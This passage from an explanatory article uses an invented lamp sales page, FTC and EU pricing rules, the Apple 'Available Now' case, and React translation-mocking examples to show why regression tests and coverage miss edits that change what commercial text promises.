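# Why functional and visual regression tests miss changes in the meaning of commercial text

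## What a regression test observes on a sales page

A regression test is an automated check that something that worked before a software change still works after it. Companies that sell through a website run such tests before publishing a new version of the site. The tests may open the pages in a browser, buy something, compare screenshots and look for obstacles to disabled customers. They are good at catching a broken checkout or a missing button, but much weaker at checking the sentences that tell a customer what the purchase includes.

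Take an invented page for a $49 lamp. It reads:

> Was $79, now $49. Sale: save up to 40%. Free delivery on orders over $75. Money-back guarantee: return it within 30 days and we will refund the full price.

An editor shortens a free delivery offer by deleting "on orders over $75". The page now offers free delivery to everyone, but the checkout still charges $6 to deliver one lamp. The shop reruns its tests, and they all pass. The screenshot comparison is set to overlook small differences, and the test that buys a single lamp still checks for a total of $55, which includes the delivery charge that the page now rules out.

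A customer who reads the new sentence can fairly expect to pay nothing for delivery, regardless of the sentence's legal effect. The page's *promise* is what a reasonable customer may take the seller to be committed to after reading it. The deleted words were a *qualifier*, a phrase that limits a claim. The edit removed 18 characters and changed the promise for every order of $75 or less.

### What the tests are for, and what they look at

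None of the shop's tests is faulty, and a company could rightly trust all four for their intended purposes. A unit test checks one small piece of the program in isolation, such as the function that calculates the delivery fee. An end-to-end test carries out a whole task in a browser, such as a purchase; *Exploring the Impact of Integrating UI Testing in CI/CD Workflows on GitHub* (2025) gives its purpose as verifying the complete functionality of a system. A screenshot test compares a picture of the page with an earlier one to catch layouts that have shifted or broken. An accessibility test checks for barriers to people who use a screen reader or navigate by keyboard.

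Each test examines only part of what a customer sees, and that part can be very small. Rößler's *Test automation without assertions for web development* gives the example of a login page. The test types in a name and a password, clicks the button and checks that a heading reads "Success!". When Rößler breaks the link to the stylesheet, the browser shows the page with no layout, but the test still passes. When he instead changes the hidden identifiers the test uses to find the input fields, the test fails, even though visitors never see those identifiers.

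Rößler, who founded the company behind an alternative tool that compares whole pages with a stored copy, concludes that ordinary tests do roughly the opposite of what they should. This seems a little harsh on the login test, since its purpose is to check whether people can log in, and they can. A test's *observation* is the part of a page or program that it extracts and compares. The login test observes only the text of one heading and the existence of two fields and a button, without which it cannot proceed, so it misses changes to anything else.

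A regression test checks so little of a sales page partly because a person has to choose each item. Kertusha, Assres and colleagues (2025) reviewed 214 papers from 2014 to 2024 in *A Survey on Web Testing*. They stress that Selenium, Playwright and similar tools mainly automate running tests, which testers still design by hand. Each extra item also adds work. As ACCU's *UI Development with BDD and Approval Testing* points out, a tester who wants to validate every field in a report needs a separate assertion (a line of test code that compares a value with the expected one) for each field, and the resulting code is slow to write and hard to maintain.

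So testers choose what to check, and in a shop it makes sense to check what the program calculates. *WebTestPilot* (2026), which describes a system that generates web tests from natural-language specifications, gives a typical example, an assertion that compares the title, quantity and price of each item in a shopping cart and then the subtotal. This is a sensible check on a cart, but it would give the same result if the delivery line on the product page promised a free lamp with every order.

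### Where the expected result comes from

A test needs something to compare its observations with. Testers call whatever they use to decide which result is right an *oracle*, such as a written expectation or an earlier version of the page. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting a reliable one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) collected 694 publications on the subject from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them into four groups. The approaches in these groups give quite different results on the lamp page.

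- **Specified oracles** judge behaviour against a formal description of what the system should do. For the lamp, the description might contain the rule that delivery is free only on orders over $75. A test that held the page's delivery line against that rule would fail after the edit.
- **Derived oracles** take their information from something else that exists already, such as documentation, records of past runs or a previous version of the system. The previous version of the lamp page still has the qualifier, so a test that compared the two delivery lines would also fail.
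- **Implicit oracles** rely on general knowledge that certain events, such as crashes, are nearly always errors. They need no knowledge of lamps or delivery. The edited page loads without trouble, so a test of this kind passes.
- **A human** decides when no automated oracle is available. A person who read the new line and knew the delivery terms would probably object, but someone has to pay for that reading. Much of the research in this last group is about reducing its cost.

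Barr and colleagues remark that specifications "rapidly fall out of date when they exist at all". As a reference for testing, an earlier version of the page has neither problem, because it already exists and customers have been using it. Nobody has to write down what the right answer would be, either. The tester runs the old version once and stores the result as text, markup or an image. Later runs compare the new result with this stored result, called the *baseline*.

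The method assumes, as Barr and colleagues spell out, that the previous version can serve as an oracle for the functionality that already existed. This is reasonable for a bug fix. They write *D*ᵢ for the oracle of version *i*, and after a purely corrective change the old oracle carries over, so *D*ᵢ₊₁ = *D*ᵢ. When the requirements themselves have changed, the new oracle has to override the old one wherever the two disagree, and somebody has to supply the new part.

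Shops often change commercial text on purpose, for example when a price changes or a sale ends. A comparison with last week's page can show that the delivery line is different, but not whether the shop meant to extend free delivery to everyone or an editor was just tidying up the wording. A person has to act as the test oracle by reviewing the difference and either rejecting it or approving the new version as the next baseline.

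In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) suggest asking what one would point to in defending an oracle's verdict. Their review concerns oracles that language models write or act as, but the question applies equally to a stored baseline, where the answer is that the page was like this before. They also observe that an oracle derived from the current code catches later changes but misses any bug already present. A baseline has the same weakness. If the shop had recorded its baseline after the delivery edit, the comparison would accept the wrong sentence and fail when somebody put the qualifier back.

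Tests also need to allow for differences that do not matter. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) describes an oracle that expects 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, even though that answer is accurate enough for its purpose. The usual fix is a *tolerance*, the amount of difference from the baseline that a test accepts as no change. Screenshot comparisons need one too, because two machines may draw the same letters slightly differently. But a tolerance is set in decimals or pixels, so a change to a short qualifier may fall within it.

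### The argument in symbols

Write *p* for the page together with the shop program behind it, *f* for the observation, *e* for the expected value, *d* for whatever measure of difference the test uses and τ for the tolerance. The test fails only if

*d*(*f*(*p*), *e*) > τ.

An exact-match test has τ = 0. If the expected value comes from a baseline, then *e* = *f*(*p*₀), where *p*₀ is the earlier page.

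Now write *m*(*p*) for the promise. Suppose an edit turns *p*₀ into *p*₁ in such a way that

*m*(*p*₁) ≠ *m*(*p*₀), but *d*(*f*(*p*₁), *e*) ≤ τ.

The delivery edit changes the promise on the page, but the purchase test still passes. In that test, *f* is the total for one lamp, *e* is $55 and the tolerance τ is 0. The total is $55 both before and after the edit, so the pass doesn't depend on the tolerance.

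A test with a different *f* can detect the same edit. Suppose *f* returns the text of the delivery line, the expected value is "Free delivery on orders over $75", and τ is still 0. After the edit, *f*(*p*₁) is "Free delivery", so the test fails. Whether a test detects the edit therefore depends on the choice of *f*, *e* and τ.

The argument has two premises:

1. A test fails only on what it observes.
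2. The observations that tests usually make do not determine the promise. Two pages can agree on *f*, to within τ, and still promise different things.

The first is close to true by definition, and Staats and colleagues include a version of it in their theory of testing. They call an oracle *sound* if a pass guarantees that the program was correct for that test. They add that oracles are rarely sound in practice, because an oracle may observe only some of the program's outputs and will then miss faults that appear in the others.

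Tests can fail for reasons that nobody planned to check, as Rößler's did when the hidden identifiers changed, so *f* has to include everything the test needs in order to run, as well as the values it compares at the end. This includes the text a test uses to find an element. The rule for finding an element is called a *locator*. The sample script in *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?* (2025) locates a login link and a button by the words printed on them, so rewording either would stop the script, even though its author may not have cared about the wording. If a test on the lamp page located the delivery line by its full text, the delivery edit would make that test fail, more or less by luck.

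The second premise is a claim about testing practice, and it has to be shown separately for each kind of test. One pair of pages with the same value of *f* but different promises is enough to prove that *f* does not determine the promise, but not that such pairs are common. For some choices of *f*, they are uncommon. If a test compares the complete text of the page with zero tolerance, every edit to the words makes it fail, and whole-page comparison comes close to this. But a stylesheet can still hide the qualifier without changing the text in the markup, and the test would then pass.

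Staats and colleagues show that an oracle which observes a superset of another's data is at least as powerful, meaning that it detects every fault the other detects. The result assumes that neither oracle raises false alarms, but a full-text comparison does. It fails when someone corrects a spelling mistake, just as it fails when someone deletes "on orders over $75". A team that has already approved dozens of harmless differences may not read the next one closely.

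### How the words reach the page

The discussion so far has assumed that the test ran, and that the page it ran on contained the edit, though neither is certain. Development teams commonly set their tests to start when a programmer submits a change to the source code, a practice called continuous integration. But the words on a sales page can be changed in several ways, some of which don't involve the source code.

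- **Source code.** A programmer types the sentence directly into the template for the page. Changing it means changing the code, so the tests start.
- **Translation files.** The template holds only a label, something like `delivery_terms`, and the program looks up the matching sentence in a file for each language. If the team keeps these files alongside the code, an edit starts the tests. If the site fetches them from an outside translation service while it is running, an edit may not.
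- **A content management system.** An editor changes the sentence in a web form and presses "publish". The sentence is in a database and the code stays exactly as it was. Unless someone has connected the publish button to the tests, nothing starts.
- **A price feed.** Another system in the company sends over current prices, and perhaps the former price or the $75 threshold as well. These can change many times a day with nobody touching the website.
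- **A script in the visitor's browser.** The server sends the original sentence, and a script replaces it after the page arrives. Shops do this to try out two versions of a line on different visitors, and some tools that rewrite live copy work in the same way. A test that reads only what the server sent will find the old words.

This leads to two different failures, which are easy to confuse because the shop sees no failed test in either case. In the first, the test ran on the edited page and passed because *f* stayed within tolerance. Fixing this takes a better observation or a smaller tolerance. In the second, the edit reached the page by a route that never triggered the test. Fixing this takes a new trigger, such as an editor publishing a change or an hourly schedule for testing the live site, because a better observation doesn't help if the test never runs.

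Fixtures can make the two hard to tell apart. A *fixture* is fixed sample data that a test uses in place of live data, so that the result does not depend on the database's current contents. Suppose the editor shortens the delivery line in the content management system on Monday, and on Tuesday a programmer changes something unrelated in the code. The tests start, but they build the lamp page from a fixture saved months ago, in which the line still reads "Free delivery on orders over $75". The tests compute *f*(*p*₀) while customers are looking at *p*₁, so even a comparison of the complete text at zero tolerance would pass. To find out which has happened, someone has to check when the last run started and where it got its text.

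## Edits that change what a page promises

Some edits to the lamp page change what a customer can expect from the shop, and others only change how a sentence sounds. An edit *changes the promise* if, for at least one purchase, a reasonable customer who had read the page would hold the seller to something different after the edit than before it. The delivery edit meets this definition because it affects anyone who buys a single lamp. A two-lamp order, at $98, qualifies for free delivery either way, but one affected purchase is enough.

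A customer can hold a seller to an action, such as a refund of $49, or to the truth of a statement. For example, "Was $79" commits a shop to having charged $79 for a lamp. The customer has nothing to collect, but she may have bought the lamp because of that claim.

### Words, readings and obligations

The words on a page, what customers understand them to mean, and what the law requires of the seller can each change while the other two stay the same.

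An edit changes only the wording when customers understand the old and new phrases the same way and the law treats them the same. The change from "Money-back guarantee" to "Satisfaction guarantee" is meant to be an example.

A change in the law can make a sentence unlawful even if nobody has edited it. Since May 2022, retailers in Germany who announce a price reduction have had to state the lowest total price of the last 30 days and use it as the reference price, according to Crowe's *No more sham discounts*. A discount label that was acceptable in April 2022 could have broken the rule in June, though shoppers presumably read it the same way.

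Customers can also come to interpret the same text differently. Shoppers who have seen many fake sales elsewhere may stop believing "Was $79", even if this shop really did charge $79 and its obligations to them haven't changed.

### How the FTC judges an advertisement

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices misleading advertising under section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC (1983) explained what it counts as deceptive in a letter to Congress, the *Policy Statement on Deception*. Two commissioners dissented, but the FTC (2016) was still using the same test more than thirty years later. It has three conditions:

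1. There is a statement, an omission or a practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The five edits to the lamp page easily meet the last condition, materiality, because each concerns a price or a guarantee. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it regards information about cost and warranties as important to consumers.

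Most of the difficulty is in the second condition. The FTC looks at the impression the whole advertisement makes ("the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately"). An accurate sentence further down may not correct the impression left by a false headline, because reasonable people may only glance at the headline. If an advertisement conveys several meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the seller is liable for that one, and misleading a "significant minority" is enough. But sellers are not liable for every misreading. In the FTC's example, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that does not make the name deceptive.

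The FTC also publishes guides with advice on complying with section 5 when making particular kinds of claim. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, still lists the three that matter here. A customer cannot sue under section 5 herself, so if the shop refuses to give her $6 back, she has to turn to contract law or a state consumer law. In what follows, what she "could demand" means what she could reasonably ask for based on the page, which might differ from what a court would award.

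### The five edits side by side

Each edit starts from the original page and leaves everything else on it alone.

| Edit | Before | After | Characters removed | Characters added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | we will refund | we may refund | 4 | 3 |
| Discount | save up to 40% | save 40% | 6 | 0 |
| Former-price | Was $79 | Was $99 | 1 | 1 |
| Delivery | Free delivery on orders over $75 | Free delivery | 19 | 0 |
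| Wording-only | Money-back guarantee | Satisfaction guarantee | 10 | 12 |

The counts include one space with each deleted phrase, so the delivery edit is 19 characters, not 18. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. The former-price edit replaces one digit and can make a true claim false, while the wording-only edit takes the most typing and may change nothing that matters.

### The two edits to the guarantee

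Before either edit, a customer who returns the lamp within 30 days can demand her $49. After the refund edit, the shop "may" refund the price, so under that wording it can refuse her request.

But the sentence still begins with "Money-back guarantee". Under the FTC's *Guides for the Advertising of Warranties and Guarantees* (1985), a seller should use that term only if it refunds the full purchase price at the purchaser's request. The seller can attach conditions if it discloses them clearly. In one of the FTC's examples, the customer has to return a watch in its original package. "May" is not a condition of this sort, because the customer can do nothing to satisfy it.

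After the edit, the heading and the sentence disagree, so a customer who skims the page still expects her money back, but one who reads carefully does not. In the FTC's view, the shop should still refund both, but it can now cite the sentence when it wants to refuse. The edit changes the promise under the definition above, because a reasonable customer who read the whole line would hold the shop to less.

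If the shop keeps refunding everyone, probably nobody will notice. Under the guide, advertisers should honour their guarantees promptly and fully, and the FTC's 1983 statement cites cases against Jay Norris and Skylark Originals for failing to honour money-back guarantees properly.

The wording-only edit, by contrast, swaps two headings that the FTC treats as interchangeable. Its guide attaches the same condition, a full refund on request, to "Satisfaction Guarantee", "Money Back Guarantee" and "Free Trial Offer". The customer can therefore demand the same $49 refund after the edit as before it.

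Customers may not see a satisfaction guarantee and a money-back guarantee as interchangeable. Some might think that a satisfaction guarantee applies only if something is wrong with the lamp, or that the shop could offer a replacement instead of a refund. The FTC's specimen of a satisfaction guarantee includes the words "If not completely satisfied", and its specimen of a money-back guarantee has no similar wording. The difference hardly matters on the lamp page, because the next words are "return it within 30 days and we will refund the full price".

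They would no longer settle it if someone had also made the refund edit. The line would then read "Satisfaction guarantee: return it within 30 days and we may refund the full price". It would no longer explicitly commit the shop to a refund, and a customer could reasonably expect much less from it than from the original. An edit that is harmless on one version of a page can therefore matter on another, so whoever judges it has to look at the surrounding text as well as the phrase that changed.

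### Free delivery

The delivery edit gives a customer who buys one lamp a claim to free delivery, so she can ask for her $6 back if she has already paid it at checkout.

Under the FTC's guide to the word "free", which dates from 1971 (FTC, 2005), a seller who offers something free with a purchase should state all the conditions clearly and conspicuously at the outset, close to the offer. A footnote marked with an asterisk does not count. The shop would therefore also conflict with the guide if its editor had moved "on orders over $75" to the bottom of the page, even though a search would still find every word. The guide covers free "merchandise or service" without naming delivery, but delivery looks like a service, and the general test of deception would still apply if the guide did not cover it.

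The checkout shows the $6 before the customer pays, but the FTC doesn't accept later disclosure as a general defence. If a deceptive claim leads to the first contact between buyer and seller, the seller may have broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth later. The money-back guarantee doesn't excuse the shop either. In a case against Sears, the FTC observed that a refund does not compensate people for the time and expense of returning what they bought.

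A shop that discovers the mistake could restore the missing words or stop charging the $6. The guide also prohibits keeping the new sentence and raising the lamp's price to $55, because customers are entitled to assume that a seller will not recover the cost of the free item by marking up the item they have to buy.

### The former price

The former-price edit makes no difference to what the customer pays. She pays $49 before and after, and there is nothing extra for her to demand at the checkout. What changes is the size of the bargain. The original page implies a discount of 30/79, or 38%. The edited page implies 50/99, or 51%. (It also contradicts itself, since it still advertises savings of "up to 40%".)

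The FTC's *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing* (1967) treat a former price as a legitimate basis for comparison if the seller genuinely offered the article at that price, on a regular basis, for a reasonably substantial period. In one example of a violation, John Doe normally sells a fountain pen for $7.50. He raises the price to $10 for a few days, knowing that hardly anyone will pay it, then goes back to $7.50 and advertises "Were $10, Now Only $7.50!" The FTC calls this obviously false. If the lamp has never cost $99, the edited page is worse than Doe's advertisement, since he did at least charge $10 for a few days. The customer sees a false bargain even if the editor only mistyped a digit.

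The guide also shows how a former price can go wrong without any change to the number:

- "Was $79" is acceptable even if nobody bought the lamp at $79, provided the shop openly offered it at that price in good faith. "Formerly sold at $79" is not, unless the shop made substantial sales at $79.
- A price from the remote past can mislead if the seller doesn't disclose how old it is. "Was $79" may be fine in the first week of a sale and misleading a year later, with the page exactly as it was.
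- A seller who advertises an article as "Reduced to $9.99" when it used to cost $10 misleads customers, although every word is true. They will assume that the reduction is bigger than a cent.

The European Union has a more mechanical rule. Article 6a of the Price Indication Directive requires a trader announcing a price reduction to give the "prior price". *Price reductions under CJEU scrutiny*, from In Principle, quotes the definition of that price as the lowest one the trader applied during a period of at least 30 days before the reduction.

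The discount supermarket Aldi Süd advertised bananas at 23% off and pineapples as a "price highlight", according to Euronews (2024). Its brochures also gave the lowest price of the last 30 days. Noerr's *Impact of the CJEU Ruling on Discount Advertising in Europe* reports Aldi's position that it could calculate the discount from its most recent price as long as it stated the 30-day low for information. A German consumers' association objected, and a court in Düsseldorf referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-330/23* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled that a trader must calculate an advertised reduction from the lowest price of the last 30 days. This applies to promotional phrases like "price highlight" as well as to percentages, as In Principle's quotation from the ruling shows.

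Whether a sale price is a discount can depend on which earlier price it is compared with. RPC's *CJEU rules on pricing display strategies of Aldi Süd* (2024) describes fruit that Aldi had sold at three prices within 30 days. The current "sale" price was the middle one, so it was an increase from the lowest.

Suppose the lamp has the same kind of history. It costs $79 for months, drops to $45 for one week, returns to $79, and goes on sale two weeks later at $49. In the United States, the shop has a fair case that $79 is genuine because it was the regular price for a long time. An EU shop with the same figures in euros could not advertise a reduction, because its prior price is €45. Customers in both places might read "Was 79, now 49" the same way, unaware of the cheaper week. Checking whether either claim is lawful requires the price history as well as the page.

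### What "up to" does

The lamp is 38% off, so "save up to 40%" is true of it. After the discount edit, the claim is "save 40%", which would bring the $79 lamp down to $47.40. A customer who takes this literally could ask the shop for the $1.60 difference. If she applies the claim to the whole sale, as the word "Sale" suggests, the gap may be much wider on other products. A $100 chair at 15% off costs $85, when she could reasonably have expected to pay $60.

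All this assumes that customers noticed "up to". The FTC commissioned an experiment on this, using an advertisement for replacement windows made by Winchester Industries, one of several companies whose energy-saving claims the agency had challenged. Hastak and Murphy (2012) report the results in *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim*.

Interviewers questioned 360 homeowners in shopping malls in five parts of the United States. Each person saw one of three versions of the advertisement, chosen at random. The first had the claim "PROVEN TO SAVE UP TO 47% ON YOUR HEATING AND COOLING BILLS!", the second left out "UP TO", and the third kept "UP TO" and added a box stating that the average owner saves about 25%. People looked at the advertisement as they normally would and handed it back before the questions began, so they answered from memory. The analysis covers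 the 344 who could identify the product and brand.

| | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%" with the 25% box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 114 | 115 | 115 |
| Reported a saving of 47%, without "up to" | 45.6% | 58.3% | 36.5% |
| Reported a saving of "up to 47%" | 26.3% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Took the ad to mean that at least half of users would save about 47% | 48.2% | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| Personally believed that at least half would | 43.0% | 45.2% | 42.6% |
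| Average saving they expected users to make | 37.1% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

Of the people who saw "up to", just under half (45.6%) dropped it and reported a plain 47%, while only 26.3% kept it. A few people (8.7%) reported an "up to" that was not in the version they had seen.

Hastak and Murphy found no statistically significant difference between the two main versions in the share of people who reported a plain 47%. They conclude that the data do not support the idea that "up to" weakens the claim. Their conclusion is fair, but the difference was close to significant. A standard calculation from the published percentages gives a p-value of about 0.055 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 25 percentage points. With only about 115 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on what people remembered. The evidence on beliefs is more persuasive, because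 people expected nearly the same average saving with the qualifier (37.1%) as without it (38.2%).

The explicit box worked a little better. Among people who saw it, 13.0% believed that all or almost all users would save about 47%, compared with 26.3% of those who saw only "up to". But only about a quarter of those shown the box remembered both the box and the 25% figure in it.

If sale shoppers behave like this, the discount edit changes the literal truth of the page more than it changes what customers believe. It might not change the shop's legal position much either, because 45.6% is surely a significant minority, and the seller is responsible for what such a minority reasonably understands. The FTC repeated its view when it released the study that advertisers who use "up to" should be able to show that consumers are likely to achieve the maximum under normal circumstances. By that standard,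 a sale in which only a few products are 40% off was already risky with "up to" in place, though deleting those words removes the shop's best argument.

Arnold & Porter's *What Is the FTC Up To* (2012) points out that earlier settlements had required "all or almost all" customers to achieve the maximum in an "up to" claim, and that the FTC's new statement did not make clear whether this still held. The lawyers, like the people in the shopping malls, were therefore unsure what "up to" meant.

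The window study's findings may not apply to a sale. A homeowner cannot check an energy saving until the bills arrive, but a shopper can see the lamp's two prices on the same page as the claim. Shoppers also know that some products in a sale have small reductions, which may make them take "up to" more seriously. Or they may have seen the phrase so often that they skip it. A shop could avoid the question by following the BBB's *Code of Advertising*, which suggests stating the smallest saving along with the largest, as in "save 10% to 40%".

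### More than one meaning

The argument about what tests observe used *m*(*p*) for the promise of a page *p*, which assumes that every page makes exactly one promise. That assumption is hard to maintain because people in the window study who had seen the same advertisement understood it to make different claims, and both readings were plausible.

A more realistic *M*(*p*) is the set of readings that a significant share of reasonable customers take from the page. An edit then changes the promise if *M*(*p*₁) ≠ *M*(*p*₀). For the original lamp page, *M* probably includes both "40% off" and "at most 40% off". The discount edit removes the second reading and leaves the first, which many customers held already. The delivery edit is a much clearer change, because it replaces "free over $75" with "free", which few careful readers could have taken from the original. If "satisfaction" and "money-back"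 mean the same to nearly everyone when the refund sentence follows, the wording-only edit leaves *M* unchanged.

The original argument still works when *M* is a set, because it only needs two pages that the test can't distinguish but that have different *M*. However, it isn't always clear what belongs in *M*, because the FTC's statement doesn't give a number for "significant minority". For some edits, there may be no agreed answer about whether *M* has changed until someone runs a survey or a court decides, so it would be unreasonable to expect an automated test to provide one.

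### Two words on Apple's website

In September 2024 Apple launched the iPhone 16, which it promoted with a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. Apple put the words "Available Now" at the top of the Apple Intelligence web page, above descriptions of the features. Several of these features were not yet available and arrived in software updates between October 2024 and March 2025. Some of the new abilities for Siri, Apple's voice assistant, were delayed beyond the original timetable.

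The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the US advertising industry's system of self-regulation, reviewed the page. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025), the NAD found that an unqualified "Available Now" above the list reasonably conveyed that everything on the list was available when the phone launched. Apple had explained the timing in footnotes and small print, but the NAD found that these were not clear enough or close enough to the claim. Apple disagreed about the features that had since become available, but agreed to follow the recommendations. 9to5Mac's *Apple told to remove 'Available now' from Apple Intelligence page* reported that Apple removed "Available now" from the banner.

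Each description could have been an accurate account of what the feature would do, but the heading turned them into a claim about what a customer could do with the phone that day. Each update made the heading more accurate without anyone editing it. For the features that had arrived by March 2025, the same two words would have been wrong in September 2024 and correct by March.

The NAD's decisions are not binding, but they can still matter in court. Customers had already brought a class action, *Landsheft v. Apple*, and their lawyers quoted the NAD's findings in an amended complaint, according to Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026). They also commissioned a survey that attributed 5.5% of the phone's price to the advertising for the improved Siri. Across some 37 million devices at an average price of about $1,110, that share came to $2.26 billion in alleged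 damages. In May 2026 Apple agreed to settle for $250 million without admitting wrongdoing.

The lawsuit covered a whole marketing campaign, including a video demonstration of Siri that Apple later withdrew, so the $250 million settlement can't be attributed to two words alone. No court ruled on whether any of the campaign was deceptive. Apple had argued that customers lose their claim to damages once the advertised features arrive. Loeb & Loeb think this could be a powerful defence in future cases, but the case settled before a court could test it. A shop that restores "on orders over $75" a week later would have a weaker version of this defence at best, since customers who bought one lamp in the meantime have still paid the $6.

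## How unit and component tests treat text

Besides unit tests of single functions, programmers write *component tests*, which build one piece of the interface, such as the box with a product's prices and terms, and check what it contains. Neither kind needs a database or a checkout. A unit test for the lamp page might cover the function that turns a number into a price:

```js
export function formatPrice(amount) {
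  return `$${amount}`;
}

test('formats a price in dollars', () => {
  expect(formatPrice(49)).toBe('$49');
});
```

The test calls `formatPrice` with 49 and expects exactly "$49". The former-price edit changes a different number, the earlier price, from 79 to 99. `formatPrice` correctly turns 99 into "$99", so the test passes whichever former price the shop supplies. A second check that 79 becomes "$79" wouldn't help, because the lamp's price history doesn't affect how a number should be formatted.

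### A key in place of the sentence

The component below displays the whole offer. It uses React, a JavaScript library for building interfaces from components, and react-i18next, which connects React to the translation library i18next.

```jsx
export function Offer({ product }) {
  const { t } = useTranslation();
  return (
    <div>
      <p>Was {formatPrice(product.formerPrice)}, now {formatPrice(product.price)}.</p>
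      <p>{t('sale.claim')}</p>
      <p>{product.delivery}</p>
      <p>{t('guarantee.body')}</p>
    </div>
  );
}
```

The prices and the delivery line come from the product record, which an editor maintains in the content management system. The sale claim and the guarantee are in a translation file, `en.json`:

```json
{
  "sale": { "claim": "Sale: save up to 40%." },
  "guarantee": {
    "body": "Money-back guarantee: return it within 30 days and we will refund the full price."
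  }
}
```

On the live site, `t('guarantee.body')` looks up the entry "body" under "guarantee" and returns the sentence. The refund edit changes "will" to "may" in this file and leaves the component as it was. A test of the component might look like this:

```jsx
jest.mock('react-i18next', () => ({
  useTranslation: () => ({ t: (key) => key }),
}));

const lamp = {
  price: 49,
  formerPrice: 79,
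  delivery: 'Free delivery on orders over $75.',
};

test('shows the offer', () => {
  render(<Offer product={lamp} />);
  screen.getByText('Was $79, now $49.');
  screen.getByText('Free delivery on orders over $75.');
  screen.getByText('guarantee.body');
});
```

The function `getByText` belongs to Testing Library, a set of tools for finding elements on a page. It throws an error unless exactly one element matches, so each of the last three queries is also a check. The first three lines replace the translation library with a substitute. After the refund edit, the test runs as follows:

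1. Jest, the program that runs the tests, loads the substitute instead of react-i18next.
2. The component calls `t('guarantee.body')`.
3. The substitute returns its input, the string "guarantee.body". Nothing opens `en.json`.
4. The component puts "guarantee.body" in its last paragraph, the query finds it there, and the test passes.

In the earlier notation, *f*(*p*₀) and *f*(*p*₁) are both "guarantee.body", so their difference is zero and a stricter tolerance can't help. The discount edit and the wording-only edit are also in `en.json`, and the test passes after those too.

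The library's own documentation recommends this substitute, known as a mock. react-i18next's *Testing* gives several versions, each with a `t` that returns the key. One goes in a separate file that Jest loads automatically, so a programmer reading the test may see no sign of it. Another example also checks which key the component passed to `t`, and includes the code comment "basically this is testing your mock and not the actual code".

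Programmers have practical reasons for doing this. Sluder (2025), a developer trying to get translated components to work in another test runner, Vitest, followed several false leads before finding the recipe in the documentation. Sluder then put the substitute in its own file so that multiple tests could use it.

A test that uses the real library may still not display the real text. The react-i18next documentation also has a sample configuration for testing without a substitute, but it loads an empty set of translations. When i18next finds no translation, it returns the key, as i18next's *Fallback* explains, so the component would again display "guarantee.body".

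The sample test in the *Testing* documentation for next-intl, another translation library, does import the real `en.json`. But it only renders the component without checking the result, so it would fail only if something threw an error. Barr and colleagues call this an implicit oracle, and it would miss all five edits.

### Four ways to test translated text

Testing Library's *React Intl* compares four ways of testing translated components. It covers a different translation library, but the same options apply to the lamp example.

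| Approach | What the test compares | After the refund edit |
|---|---|---|
| Type the English sentence into the test | The current sentence with the typed one | Fails |
| Replace the translation library | The key with the key | Passes |
| Load the real library and use it to look up the expected sentence | The current sentence with itself | Passes |
| Do the same, and store a copy of the sentence in the test | The current sentence with the stored copy | Fails until someone updates the copy |

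In the third approach, the test takes its expected value from the same file that supplies the page's text. If "will" becomes "may" in that file, both sides of the comparison change and the test still passes. This test is easy to mistake for a check on the wording because it reads the real sentence and requires an exact match.

Testing Library lists as an advantage that a team can update the message file "without worrying about breaking tests". It says the drawback of typing the sentence into the tests is that they must be updated after any copy change. This seems right for button labels, since nobody wants a test to fail because "Add to basket" has become "Add to cart". But for a guarantee, the failed test is the only sign the programmer gets that the promise has changed.

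Testing Library does acknowledge the risk of replacing the library, warning that tests may check message identifiers "but not enough about content".

### Fixtures with their own product text

The delivery check in the lamp test misses the delivery edit because it checks text from the fixture `lamp`, which the edit doesn't change. The check looks much stricter than the guarantee check, since it requires an exact match with the complete sentence, including the qualifier.

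The test would also pass if the fixture and the query both contained "Delivery text goes here". The former-price edit doesn't cause a failure either, because the fixture still gives a former price of $79.

The test is still useful because it shows that the component displays whatever delivery line it receives, and it would fail if a programmer accidentally removed the paragraph.

Some components fetch their own product data over the network. Programmers can intercept those requests and answer them with prepared data, and Sluder normally uses a tool called Mock Service Worker to do this. The component then runs the same code as on the live site, but it still displays a delivery line that a programmer wrote for the test.

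### Full coverage

Teams often judge their tests by *line coverage*, the percentage of executable lines that run during the tests. web.dev's *Four common types of code coverage* gives the example of a small coffee program whose tests run five of its eight executable lines, for a line coverage of 62.5%. *Branch coverage* measures whether the tests take both the true and the false path through each condition.

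A coverage tool can measure which code runs during tests by adding counters to the code. In a simplified example from Vitest, a counter goes up by one each time a function runs. The counter records that the function ran, but not whether a test checked the result.

`formatPrice` and `Offer` contain three executable statements: the `return` in `formatPrice`, and the `useTranslation` call and `return` in `Offer`. Rendering `Offer` once runs all three. Neither function has branches, so the lamp test achieves full statement and branch coverage of this code.

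The five edits leave coverage at 100% because they change a translation file and a product record, which contain no executable statements. Typing the guarantee directly into the component wouldn't change this, because the line would run whatever words it contained. Coverage would stay at 100% even if someone deleted all three `getByText` checks and left only the call to `render`.

### Mutation testing

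*Mutation testing* addresses this weakness by checking whether the tests can detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on them. If a test fails, it has *killed* the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant has *survived*, and the programmer may need a better test. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants killed.

The delivery fee shows how well this can work on code. Suppose the shop calculates it like this:

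```js
export function deliveryFee(total) {
  return total > 75 ? 0 : 6;
}
```

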